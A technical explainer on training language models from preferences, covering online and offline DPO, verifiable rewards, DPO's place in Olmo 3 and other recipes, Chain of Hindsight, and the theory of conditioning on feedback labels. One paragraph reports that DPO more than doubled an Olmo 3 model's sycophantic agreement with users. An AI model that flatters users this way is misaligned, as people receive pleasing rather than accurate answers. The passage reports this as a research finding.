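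The offline run also used the starting model's own answers, scored in the same way, so the gap can't come from another model's writing style or from a better judge. The runs differed in whether the answers were updated as the policy changed. This fits the earlier theoretical point that DPO's loss doesn't constrain answers missing from the data. As training changes the policy, a fixed set of pairs covers less of the policy's output.

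The answers didn't have to come from the latest weights. On maths, loading new weights only once every 100 updates scored 58.9, as good as online DPO. That interval made training unstable on general requests, where Lanchantin and colleagues had to load new weights every 5 or 10 updates. Using answers from recent weights also seems to reduce likelihood displacement. In the maths runs, the log-probability of the chosen answers didn't fall much, and adding an SFT term to the loss didn't help. Pang and colleagues had found that term important when the model wrote new answers only once per round.

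However, online DPO gives up much of DPO's simplicity because it has to generate text during training and needs a reward model or some other source of labels. It still has no value model, but neither does GRPO, so its remaining advantages are smaller. Each update uses two answers per prompt, while GRPO uses a larger group. Many machines can also generate answers in parallel without waiting for the next update, if they reload the weights only occasionally.

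Repeated rounds of DPO don't always match PPO. In the safety experiment by Xu and colleagues, DPO on the original dataset produced a model whose answers were safe 71.8% of the time. When the same starting model wrote its own answers and a reward model labelled them, the rate was 86.7% after one round, 99.7% after two and 99.9% after three. But after four rounds, helpfulness was still −2.96, far below PPO's 4.47. The programming results in the table above also favoured PPO over repeated rounds. The rounds were few and large, with thousands of answers in each, so more frequent updates might have done better.

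Online training can be worse than offline training when the reward model's scores are unreliable. *CroCo* (2026) tested both on Danish with EuroLLM, a European model with 9 billion parameters. Offline DPO raised the average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, and the gain lasted. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. *CroCo* attributes this to online training continually optimising against the reward model, which amplifies the model's biases, while offline training uses it only once, to label the data.

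The same thing may have happened, less visibly, in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. The model trained online only on general requests improved greatly on AlpacaEval 2, but its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. It also tended to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. When they trained on general requests and maths problems together, Math500 rose to 57.3 and AlpacaEval 2 to 65.6. In these experiments, the choice of what to reward made a larger difference than whether they used DPO or GRPO.

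### Rewards that a program can check

Training on tasks such as maths and programming doesn't need human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards an answer if a program confirms that it is right, for example by checking the final number or running tests on the code. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) names GRPO as the most common algorithm for online training. DPO can use the same checks by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one, as in the maths runs above.

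*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms on GSM8K, using the same code and Qwen 2.5 models for all of them. The table shows the share of problems solved at three model sizes.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| Offline DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
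| A version of GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not tested |

No method did best at every model size. The version of GRPO tested beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters but was slightly behind at 0.5 billion. At 7 billion parameters, DPO gained 8.0 points while SFT gained almost nothing. Li ran no reinforcement learning at that size, so the table doesn't show whether GRPO would have kept its lead. The 7-billion-parameter runs also trained only small sets of add-on weights, but a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model suggests that this didn't cause the change in ranking.

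Reinforcement learning's lead on GSM8K may come largely from models learning to present answers in the expected form. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under the strict rule for reading off the final answer, but 62.9% under a more lenient one. When Li tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a harder set of problems, five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another.

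The details of the reinforcement learning algorithm made a large difference. Two other versions of GRPO solved 39.6% and 5.2% of the GSM8K problems at 1.5 billion parameters, both well below DPO. Changes to DPO's loss mattered less. Li trained 19 variants five times each, and none beat ordinary DPO by a statistically significant margin. ORPO came closest, scoring 4.1 points higher than DPO. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but was the best method at 7 billion.

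### DPO in current training recipes

Many developers now use both DPO and reinforcement learning. The clearest record comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its models with their training data and code. Ai2 trained Tülu 3 (November 2024) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 went through the same three stages but needed higher learning rates than Tülu 3.

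Olmo 3, from late 2025, kept this order and extended it to models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report scores after each stage for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
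| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

DPO produced most of the total gain on the first three benchmarks. It slightly lowered the scores on MATH and IFEval, and reinforcement learning then raised both. The jump on IFEval is unsurprising because about 30,000 of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage trained the model to follow instructions that a program can check.

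Ettinger and colleagues tested whether DPO and reinforcement learning could replace each other, which scores after successive stages don't show. They ran reinforcement learning (RLVR) for 1,000 steps with and without DPO before it, and averaged the results over ten benchmarks. SFT alone scored 70.1, SFT with DPO 72.7, SFT with RLVR 71.9, and all three stages 74.1. These are single runs, so the difference of 0.8 points between DPO and RLVR means little. But all three stages together scored higher than SFT with either DPO or RLVR, which suggests that models learn partly different things from the two methods.

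Olmo 3 also gives the best evidence that DPO's rejected answers are useful. Its pairs combine chosen answers from a large Qwen model with rejected answers from a much smaller one. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on the chosen answers alone, a development version of the model fell from an average score of 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. They suspect that the chosen answers were weaker than the material the model had already seen in SFT, so copying them did harm, but that the model could still learn from the contrast with much worse answers.

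DPO needs its answers generated only once, while reinforcement learning generates new text throughout training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, generating this text took about 14 times as much computing power as updating the model. The original run lasted about 15 days, which better software later cut to 6. Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping DPO early was important for good results, but the gains from reinforcement learning continued for longer. VentureBeat reported that Ai2 turned the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1 by running reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, which added more than 5 points on AIME.

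DPO can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users in order to please them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage, and that reinforcement learning didn't remove the increase.

Meta's Llama 3 (July 2024) used DPO without any online reinforcement learning. In each of six rounds, Meta trained a reward model, sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the best ones for SFT and then ran DPO. The best models from each round generated the answers for the next. This account comes from Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation in which Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, compare the recipes leading developers have published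 since InstructGPT.

In their account, DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained mainly with large-scale reinforcement learning. Timbers says most developers now handle preferences within the reinforcement learning stage, for example through a reward model. The review's summaries of 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, list no DPO stage. For several of these models, developers instead trained separate specialist models in areas such as maths and programming, each with its own reinforcement learning. A general model then writes answers and learns to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities on them. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each combine more than ten specialists this way.

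Lambert's explanation for the change is that DPO is most useful for fixing flaws left by SFT on other models' answers. Olmo 3 had such flaws because it learned largely from Qwen and DeepSeek outputs, which were unlike its own. A laboratory that generates its SFT data with its own models would have less to gain from DPO. Lambert calls this a hypothesis, and the review contains no experiment that adds DPO to one of the newer recipes. Timbers thinks fashion explains some of the change, and points to Nemotron 3 Super, an earlier Nvidia model that gained a lot from a conventional RLHF stage after most developers had stopped using one.

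Model size may matter too. The largest developers can afford long reinforcement learning runs and many specialists, while Olmo 3 has at most 32 billion parameters and was built by a much smaller team. In *Olmo 3*, an Interconnects post about the release, Lambert writes that neither SFT nor reinforcement learning is enough by itself for models of this intermediate size. He expects DPO to keep working for teams that are building a training recipe from scratch and want the most improvement from limited computing power.

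## How does Chain of Hindsight train a model on feedback?

Chain of Hindsight (CoH) trains a model by next-token prediction on answers preceded by feedback labels, such as "Good:" or "Bad:". It learns from the same kind of preference pairs as DPO, but its loss does not compare the probabilities of the two answers. To get a good answer from the trained model, one puts "Good:" after the prompt and lets the model continue.

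The word "hindsight" refers to the order of events. People judge an answer after a model writes it, but in the training text the judgement comes before the answer. The model can therefore learn what kind of answer follows each judgement.

### From a preference pair to training text

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen answer is "Canberra" and the rejected answer is "Sydney". The code that Liu and colleagues released can turn this pair into four texts, where p stands for positive feedback and n for negative:

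| Option | Training text |
|---|---|
| p | What is the capital of Australia? Good: Canberra |
| n | What is the capital of Australia? Bad: Sydney |
| np | What is the capital of Australia? Bad: Sydney Good: Canberra |
| pn | What is the capital of Australia? Good: Canberra Bad: Sydney |

The texts with two answers are the chains that give the method its name. By default, the code includes all four types, so each answer appears alone, before the other one, and after it. Another option, "aux", adds more varied feedback and makes the dataset larger.

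The labels are often longer than "Good:" and "Bad:". Liu and colleagues wrote templates for each task, such as these, with the dots standing for the answers:

- "A good summary: …, a worse summary: …"
- "You are a helpful assistant: …, you are an unhelpful assistant: …"
- "A bad answer is …, a good answer is …"

The training procedure picks a template at random and fills in the answers according to their ratings. Every template shows which of the two answers people preferred. Liu and colleagues use ordinary phrases because a pretrained model has already learned their meaning to some extent, whereas it would have to learn the meaning of an arbitrary symbol entirely from the feedback data.

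One Chain of Hindsight template puts the judgement between the two answers, as in "… is a less preferred answer compared with …". A language model predicts text from left to right, so it predicts the worse answer before the label marking it as worse appears. Whether this is harmful depends on which tokens count in the loss.

### Which tokens count

The loss is the usual next-token loss with some tokens left out. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of a training text, it is

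$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoH}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for the tokens of the answers and 0 for the tokens of the labels. The model still uses the labels as context when it predicts the answers. (In the formula that Liu and colleagues print, $m_i$ multiplies the probability inside the logarithm, so a single label token would make the whole product zero. Their description makes it clear that they mean to leave the label tokens out.)

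Liu and colleagues exclude the labels because training on them makes the model worse at generating answers. A model that had learned to predict labels might, for example, finish a good answer and then write "Bad:" and a second answer.

The CoH paper is less clear about which answers in a chain count toward the loss. Its formula includes every answer, but the paper also describes averaging the loss over the tokens of the last answer. For example, suppose the text is "Bad: Sydney Good: Canberra", each city is one token, and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 and "Canberra" 0.6. If both answers count, the average loss is 0.86, and training makes "Sydney" more likely after "Bad:" and "Canberra" more likely after "Good:". If only the last answer counts, the loss is 0.51, and "Sydney" is only context.

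To see how much this matters, write $g$ for the good label and $b$ for the bad one, and sort the possible terms into two groups. One group covers answers that have only the prompt and a label before them:

$$L_{\text{alone}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, g) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, b)$$

The other covers answers that come after the rival answer:

$$L_{\text{after}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, b, y_l, g) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, g, y_w, b)$$

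The single-answer texts (p and n) contribute $L_{\text{alone}}$. The chains contribute $L_{\text{alone}} + L_{\text{after}}$ if every answer counts, and $L_{\text{after}}$ if only the last one does. Ignoring the averaging over tokens, the total for all four types of text is therefore $2L_{\text{alone}} + L_{\text{after}}$ if every answer counts and $L_{\text{alone}} + L_{\text{after}}$ if only the last one does. Under the code's default options, this ambiguity changes only the relative weight of $L_{\text{alone}}$ and $L_{\text{after}}$.

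Whether the loss counts every answer or only the last would matter a great deal in a run that used only chains. If only the last answer counted, the loss would contain no $L_{\text{alone}}$, and the model would never practise writing a good answer directly after a prompt, which is what people later ask it to do. For the template with the judgement in the middle, counting only the last answer is clearly better, because counting every answer would amount to plain SFT on the rejected answer, with no label to set it apart.

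Every term in CoH's loss raises the probability of some answer. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer, whereas CoH raises it after "Bad:". After "Good:", "Sydney" becomes less likely only because "Canberra" becomes more likely and the probabilities have to add up to 1. CoH therefore lacks the downward push that causes DPO's squeezing effect. But it depends on the model learning to respond differently to the two labels. The same weights produce the answer after either label, so if the labels had little effect on the output, the model would learn to write both kinds of answer whichever label it was given.

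### Guarding against copying and forgetting

The model can often predict the second answer in a chain by copying the first, because the chosen and rejected answers in a pair are often similar. Liu and colleagues give Anthropic's dialogue dataset as an example. Copying lowers the loss but teaches the model little about what makes an answer good, and it doesn't help after training, when there is no earlier answer to copy.

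As a remedy, Liu and colleagues randomly hide between 0% and 5% of the earlier tokens during training, so that the model has to predict what follows without them. This resembles dropout, a standard way to prevent overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network. Liu, Abbeel and others proposed the technique for language models in general in 2022, calling it "forgetful causal masking".

Hiding so few tokens can discourage copying only slightly. If two 100-token summaries share 90 tokens and 5% of the first summary is hidden, a model could still copy about 85 of those 90 tokens. The single-answer texts probably discourage copying more, because they contain no earlier answer to copy from. The first answer in each chain probably does too, if it counts in the loss.

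The other safeguard is against forgetting, since fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can make a model worse at other tasks. Like OpenAI with InstructGPT, Liu and colleagues add the ordinary next-token loss on pretraining text, and they give it a weight of 1.5. They also add this loss to the methods they compare with CoH, so it doesn't give CoH an advantage. The released code reads the feedback data and the pretraining text as two separate streams, and its example command takes the pretraining text from C4, a large collection of web pages.

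Unlike the KL penalty in the classic objective, the pretraining term grows only when the model gets worse at predicting general text. Web pages rarely contain a prompt followed by "A helpful answer:", so the model could completely change its answers in that context with little effect on this term. How far the model changes in CoH depends mostly on the data, along with the learning rate and the length of training.

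### Generating an answer

To generate an answer, Liu and colleagues give the trained model the prompt and the positive label, with no bad answer in between. In the released code, the chat program automatically inserts the label "An helpful answer:" after the user's message, and the model continues from there. The label adds only a few tokens, so generation takes practically the same amount of compute as with any other fine-tuned model.

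The prompt must include a positive label similar to those used in training. Without it, the model has no signal that a good answer should come next, and a negative label would steer it towards a bad one. A model trained with DPO needs no label, because DPO changes the answers it gives to the prompt alone.

The prompt with a positive label has the same form as the p texts and the opening of the pn texts. It matches the np text, "Bad: … Good: …", less well, although Liu and colleagues use that as their main example. In np texts, the model learns to write a good answer after seeing a bad one, but in use it has to write a good answer without seeing a bad one first. The model therefore has to learn something from these pairs that carries over to prompts without a bad answer.

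### What the chain adds to conditional SFT

Without the chains, CoH becomes conditional SFT, which is supervised fine-tuning on single answers, each preceded by a label of its quality. In the released code, this is the setting "p,n", and its loss is $L_{\text{alone}}$. With the setting "p", the model trains only on the chosen answers, still preceded by their label, which ordinary SFT would leave out.

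Unlike ordinary SFT, conditional SFT uses the rejected answers, but it turns a relative judgement into an absolute one. A labeller who prefers B to C hasn't said that B is good, but conditional SFT still labels it "Good:". In the toy case from the earlier sections, A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%. If the dataset contains as many comparisons of B with A as of B with C, B is labelled good in 27% of the former and 73% of the latter, or half the time overall. The label therefore depends partly on which answer B was compared with, and the model isn't shown that answer.

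A chain puts the rival answer in the model's context. After "Bad: C Good:", the model can learn that the next answer should be better than C, and after "Bad: B Good:", that it should be better than B. $L_{\text{after}}$ adds this comparison to training. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained on such comparisons learns to identify and correct errors, much as people learn from seeing a weak attempt next to a stronger one.

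When the trained model is in use, it has only the prompt and the label, without another answer for comparison. The training signal for this situation is $L_{\text{alone}}$, which has the same mixed labels for B as conditional SFT. The chains can help only indirectly, through the weights that both situations share. For instance, practice at improving on a bad answer may help the model distinguish good answers from bad ones more sharply. This is plausible, and labellers preferred CoH's summaries to those of conditional SFT by 42% to 30%, with the rest tied, but the loss does not guarantee it.

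### Where the idea comes from

Reinforcement learning researchers had already used hindsight to help agents learn from failed attempts. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) applies to tasks with a goal, such as moving an object to a given spot. If a robot pushes the object to the wrong place, the training program stores the attempt a second time as a success, with the place where the object ended up as the goal. According to *ARCHER* (2018), the resulting balance of successful and unsuccessful attempts makes up for rewards that are too rare to learn from.

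CoH does something similar with text. It labels a rejected answer "Bad:", so the model can train on it as an example of a bad answer. Unlike hindsight experience replay, CoH does not need reinforcement learning or a measure of how far an attempt ended from its goal, because human judgements supply the labels and the model trains by next-token prediction.

Treating reinforcement learning as sequence prediction also predates CoH. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on records of past play in which each action followed the situation and the "return", the total reward still to come. To get good play, they gave the model a high return and had it predict the matching actions. This method matched or exceeded the best offline reinforcement learning methods of its type on Atari games and several other benchmarks, without a value model. Conditional SFT uses the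 same idea, with a verbal label instead of a number.

CTRL, a language model from 2019, was trained on texts that began with a control token, a code for the text's type or source. A user could then choose a code to get text of that kind. Liu and colleagues describe CoH as an extension of this approach from a single control token to a sequence of them, each with its own example.

Two other groups had closely related ideas at about the same time. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, presents Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), which keeps the model's answer and rewrites the instruction to fit it. If the model was asked for a correct solution and produced a wrong one, the instruction can be changed to ask for a wrong solution, and the pair can still be used as a training example. On 12 reasoning tasks from the BigBench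 collection, HIR performed about as well as SFT or better. Korbak and colleagues used labels during pretraining to condition a model on human preferences.

Liu and colleagues treat both methods as chains of length one, since each label comes with a single answer. They also consider CoH's training objective an advantage over HIR's, because CoH needs only the next-token loss, while HIR adds a contrastive loss and an entropy term. Abbeel co-wrote the papers on hindsight experience replay, Decision Transformer, HIR and CoH, which helps explain the similarity between the methods.

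Liu and Abbeel also built the Agentic Transformer (2023), a version of CoH for control tasks such as moving a simulated robot. Its training sequences contain several attempts at the same task in order of increasing reward, so the model learns to produce actions that improve on earlier attempts.

### What CoH saves and what it costs

CoH replaces the classic pipeline's three stages with one. Liu and colleagues train a pretrained model directly on the labelled texts, without a separate SFT stage. CoH doesn't load a reward, value or reference model, so it needs only as much memory as SFT, which is less than half of what PPO needs by the byte counts used earlier.

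The main drawback is longer training text, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. Suppose a prompt has 300 tokens and each answer has 200. Not counting labels, the two single-answer texts have 500 tokens each and the two chains have 700 each, so the four texts for one pair total 2,400 tokens. This total excludes the pretraining text that CoH also processes. SFT on the chosen answer would process 500 tokens, and DPO would process 1,000 with the policy and another 1,000 with the reference model. Using only one of the four texts for each pair would reduce CoH's total to about 600 tokens per pair on average.

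Sequence length also limits how many answers fit into one chain. The released code uses sequences of 1,024 tokens by default, which is enough for the pair above. But a ranking of nine answers, the most that OpenAI's labellers had to compare at once, would take 2,100 tokens with the same prompt. One would have to split it into shorter chains, which loses part of the comparison, or use longer sequences, which require more computation. The computation for attention grows with the square of the length, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones.

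A less obvious drawback of dropping the reward model is that CoH cannot score new answers, whereas PPO and online DPO can. Liu and colleagues trained the model only on answers that people had already compared, taken from three public datasets of web-based question answering, dialogue and summaries. They suggest collecting new preferences as the model improves, but people or another model would then have to judge its answers, which would bring back part of what CoH removed.

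## What does a model trained on feedback labels produce when asked for a good answer?

A model that had learned perfectly from feedback labels would respond to "Good:" by imitating the answers people marked as better. It would write good answers more often than before, but only as often as they appear among those answers in its training data. DPO can make good answers more frequent than that, because it has a setting for how strongly to act on a preference.

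This follows from an idealised derivation that assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the result, and training texts that each contain one answer, as in conditional SFT. The chains of answers that distinguish CoH are discussed at the end of the section.

### Bayes' rule applied to a label

Suppose the reference model writes both answers of every pair independently, and a labeller picks the better one. Let $g$ stand for the good label, and let $P(g \mid x, y)$ be the chance that answer $y$ wins against another answer from the reference model. The next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. Bayes' rule gives those frequencies:

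$$\pi(y \mid x, g) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(g \mid x, y)}{P(g \mid x)}$$

Exactly one answer in each pair gets the good label, so $P(g \mid x)$ is one half for every prompt, and the right-hand side becomes $2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(g \mid x, y)$. Since $P(g \mid x, y)$ can't exceed 1, no answer can become more than twice as likely as under the reference model. If the reference model gives an excellent answer once in a thousand times, the trained model gives it at most twice in a thousand, even if that answer is preferred to every other answer.

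The same expression is also the frequency of $y$ among the chosen answers, so SFT on the chosen answers alone, without labels, has the same target.

The answers in a dataset often come from other models, as they did for CoH. In that case, the full set of answers replaces the reference model in the formula. The model is trained to write like the better half of that set after "Good:", whether or not those answers are better than its own.

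### The toy case under conditioning

In the toy case from the earlier sections, A beats B in 73% of comparisons and C in 88%, and an answer compared with itself wins half the time. If the reference model generates the rival answer, A's chance of winning is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.88, or about 0.73. A's new probability is twice this chance multiplied by A's reference probability of 0.2.

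| Answer | Reference model | Chance of winning | After "Good:" | DPO, beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The expected reward rises from 0.90 to 1.11 with conditioning and to 1.38 with DPO. If each model always gave its most likely answer, the conditioned model would give B and the DPO model would give A. DPO with a beta of about 2.4 would also have an expected reward of 1.11, with nearly the same probabilities as conditioning (0.30, 0.50 and 0.20). So in this example, conditioning acts like DPO with a strong, fixed KL penalty.

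Inconsistent labels explain part of the weakness. If labellers always preferred the answer with the higher reward, the probabilities after "Good:" would be 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09. Best-of-2 sampling, which draws two answers and keeps the better one, produces the same probabilities. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best of $n$ answers beats a fresh answer from the reference model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, and that the KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For $n = 2$, these limits are two thirds and 0.19.

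Ranking more answers and labelling only the best one "Good:" raises the limit on how much more likely the label can make any single answer. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of divergences between best-of-$n$ sampling and the original model. In the limiting case, the bound implies that best-of-$n$ sampling makes any single answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the original model.

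### Why DPO can go beyond the chosen answers

When asked for a good answer, a model trained with CoH weights each possible answer by how often it wins comparisons. DPO fits the difference in reward between answers that would explain those wins, and applies it with a strength set by the parameter beta.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that makes the comparison easier. They assume that the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy with the lowest DPO loss is then

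$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Conditioning on the good label gives just $\pi_w$. DPO also divides by $\pi_l$, so an answer that is common among the rejected ones loses probability even if it is common among the chosen ones too. (In the toy case, the formula gives 0.44, 0.45 and 0.11 at a beta of 1, slightly off the exact DPO result. The two answers in a real pair aren't independent, because the labeller decides which is which by comparing them.)

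If the reference model wrote the rejected answers and beta is 1, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_l$ cancel, and DPO has the same target as conditioning. Pan and colleagues argue from this case that DPO can't be expected to produce answers much better than the chosen ones. In their experiments, raising the quality of the chosen answers consistently improved the result, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference.

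Olmo 3 is a counterexample because DPO improved it, while further SFT on the same chosen answers made it worse. The formula suggests that DPO helped because it started from Olmo's own distribution and shifted it in the direction of the difference between the large Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers and the small one that wrote the rejected answers. A model conditioned on "Good:" would instead have been trained to imitate the large model.

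DPO can raise an answer's probability more than conditioning can, so errors in the inferred reward can do more harm. If an answer wins every comparison by luck, conditioning at most doubles its probability, whereas DPO has no such limit.

### Conditioning as a penalised reward problem

The classic objective can be read as an application of Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior (the belief before seeing evidence) and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, which makes the best policy the posterior (the updated belief). They argue that this explains the KL penalty better than reinforcement learning does, because without the penalty the policy would collapse onto the best answer even if the reward were perfect. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof.

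With a feedback label, the evidence is $P(g \mid x, y)$. The two updates are the same if beta is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, prove this for feedback in general. Conditioning on positive feedback solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log P(g \mid x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

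Conditioning methods such as CoH have a target of the same form as DPO's, but they fix beta at 1 and use a different reward.

That reward hardly distinguishes good answers from excellent ones. If one answer gets the good label 90% of the time and another 99%, the log-probabilities of that label differ by only 0.10. If those percentages were win rates against the same rival answer, the two answers' Bradley-Terry rewards would differ by 2.4. For poor answers, the two measures nearly agree. Rates of 1% and 10% differ by 2.3 in log-probability and 2.4 in Bradley-Terry reward. Conditioning is therefore much better at avoiding bad answers than at finding the best ones.

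This weakness disappears for tasks with right and wrong answers. Suppose a program gives the good label to all correct answers and no others, and the reference model is right 10% of the time. The good label then covers 10% of the answers instead of half, so correct answers become ten times as likely and wrong ones never appear. Luo and colleagues show that this policy has the highest possible accuracy. A real model falls short because it must predict which answers to a new problem would earn the label.

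Even when the target $\pi^*$ is the same, reinforcement learning on this objective minimises $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$, while training on labelled text minimises $\mathrm{KL}[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi]$. Luo and colleagues choose the second because it needs only samples of feedback, and nobody can calculate the exact probability that a person will praise an answer. If the network can't match the target, minimising the first tends to concentrate the policy on some of the likely answers, while minimising the second tends to spread it over all of them.

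### Making the effect stronger

One way past the factor of two is to repeat the process. The trained model writes new answers after the positive label, people or another model judge them, and training continues on the results. If the judge's standards stay the same, every round multiplies each answer's probability by $P(g \mid x, y)$ again, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. After $k$ rounds, the policy is

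$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(g \mid x, y)^k$$

This is the best policy for the penalised problem above with a beta of $1/k$, so more rounds have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. In Luo and colleagues' maths experiments, repeated rounds raised accuracy well above the level reached by training on fixed data.

With preference pairs, the rivals improve from round to round as well, because the current model writes both answers. The toy case then develops like this:

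| Rounds | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 1.48 |

Three rounds are enough to overtake DPO at a beta of 1. Rare answers take longer because each round can at most double an answer's probability. An answer with a probability of one in a million would need at least 20 rounds to become certain. CoH trains on a fixed dataset, which corresponds to a single round.

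Another way is to exaggerate the label's effect while generating. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, train one network both with and without labels, and then extrapolate from the difference:

$$\log \pi_s(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + s\big[\log \pi(y \mid x, g) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The strength $s$ is the exponent on $P(g \mid x, y)$, so a strength of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. It plays the role of $1/\beta$ but can be changed without retraining. In the toy case, a strength of 3 gives probabilities of 0.49, 0.45 and 0.06. Frans and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, where it sometimes doubled the success rate of ordinary conditioning, but performance fell when the strength was too high. A language model would have to apply the formula one token at a time, which only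 approximates the result for whole answers.

### When learning from returns works

Researchers have studied conditioning more thoroughly in reinforcement learning, where methods such as Decision Transformer condition on the return, the total reward of an episode. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, start from the same Bayes formula, with the policy that produced the data in place of the reference model. They prove that the trained policy's average return falls short of the requested return by at most

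$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and $\alpha$ is the smallest share, across all starting points, of episodes that reach the requested return. The proof also requires lowering the requested return by each reward as the policy earns it. The method is reliable when outcomes involve little luck and the data contain enough episodes with the requested return.

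Conditioning on a high return selects lucky actions along with good ones. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, while another returns 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0. A policy asked for a return of 1 always chooses the second action, which returns 0.1 on average. Asking for 0.9 would solve the problem here, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example in which no requested return makes the policy always choose the good action. In that example, the good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time, but the good action appears in only 10% of the data. Conditioning on success raises its share only to 50%.

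Preference labels resemble that second example. Choosing a token always adds that token to the answer, so writing the text involves no luck in itself. But the label depends partly on luck, because a different labeller or rival answer could change it.

The other condition, enough examples, creates a trade-off between how strongly a label affects the output and how many texts carry it. A label for the top 1% of answers could make those answers up to 100 times as likely, but only one text in a hundred would carry it. A label for the better answer in each pair covers half the texts but has a correspondingly weaker effect. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the method with rare successes in a simulated navigation task. It failed when a ring of penalties around the goal made high returns very rare, but worked well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

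Conditioning on returns also can't combine the good beginning of one episode with the good ending of another. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, illustrate this with three recorded episodes whose returns are 80, 81 and 75. Asking for 81 reproduces the second episode, although combining steps from different episodes would give a higher return. They instead ask, at every step, for the highest remaining return that any recorded episode achieved from the same situation. This is unlikely to help much with single answers from a language model, because two answers rarely share the same text after they first differ.

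### What bad answers and chains can add

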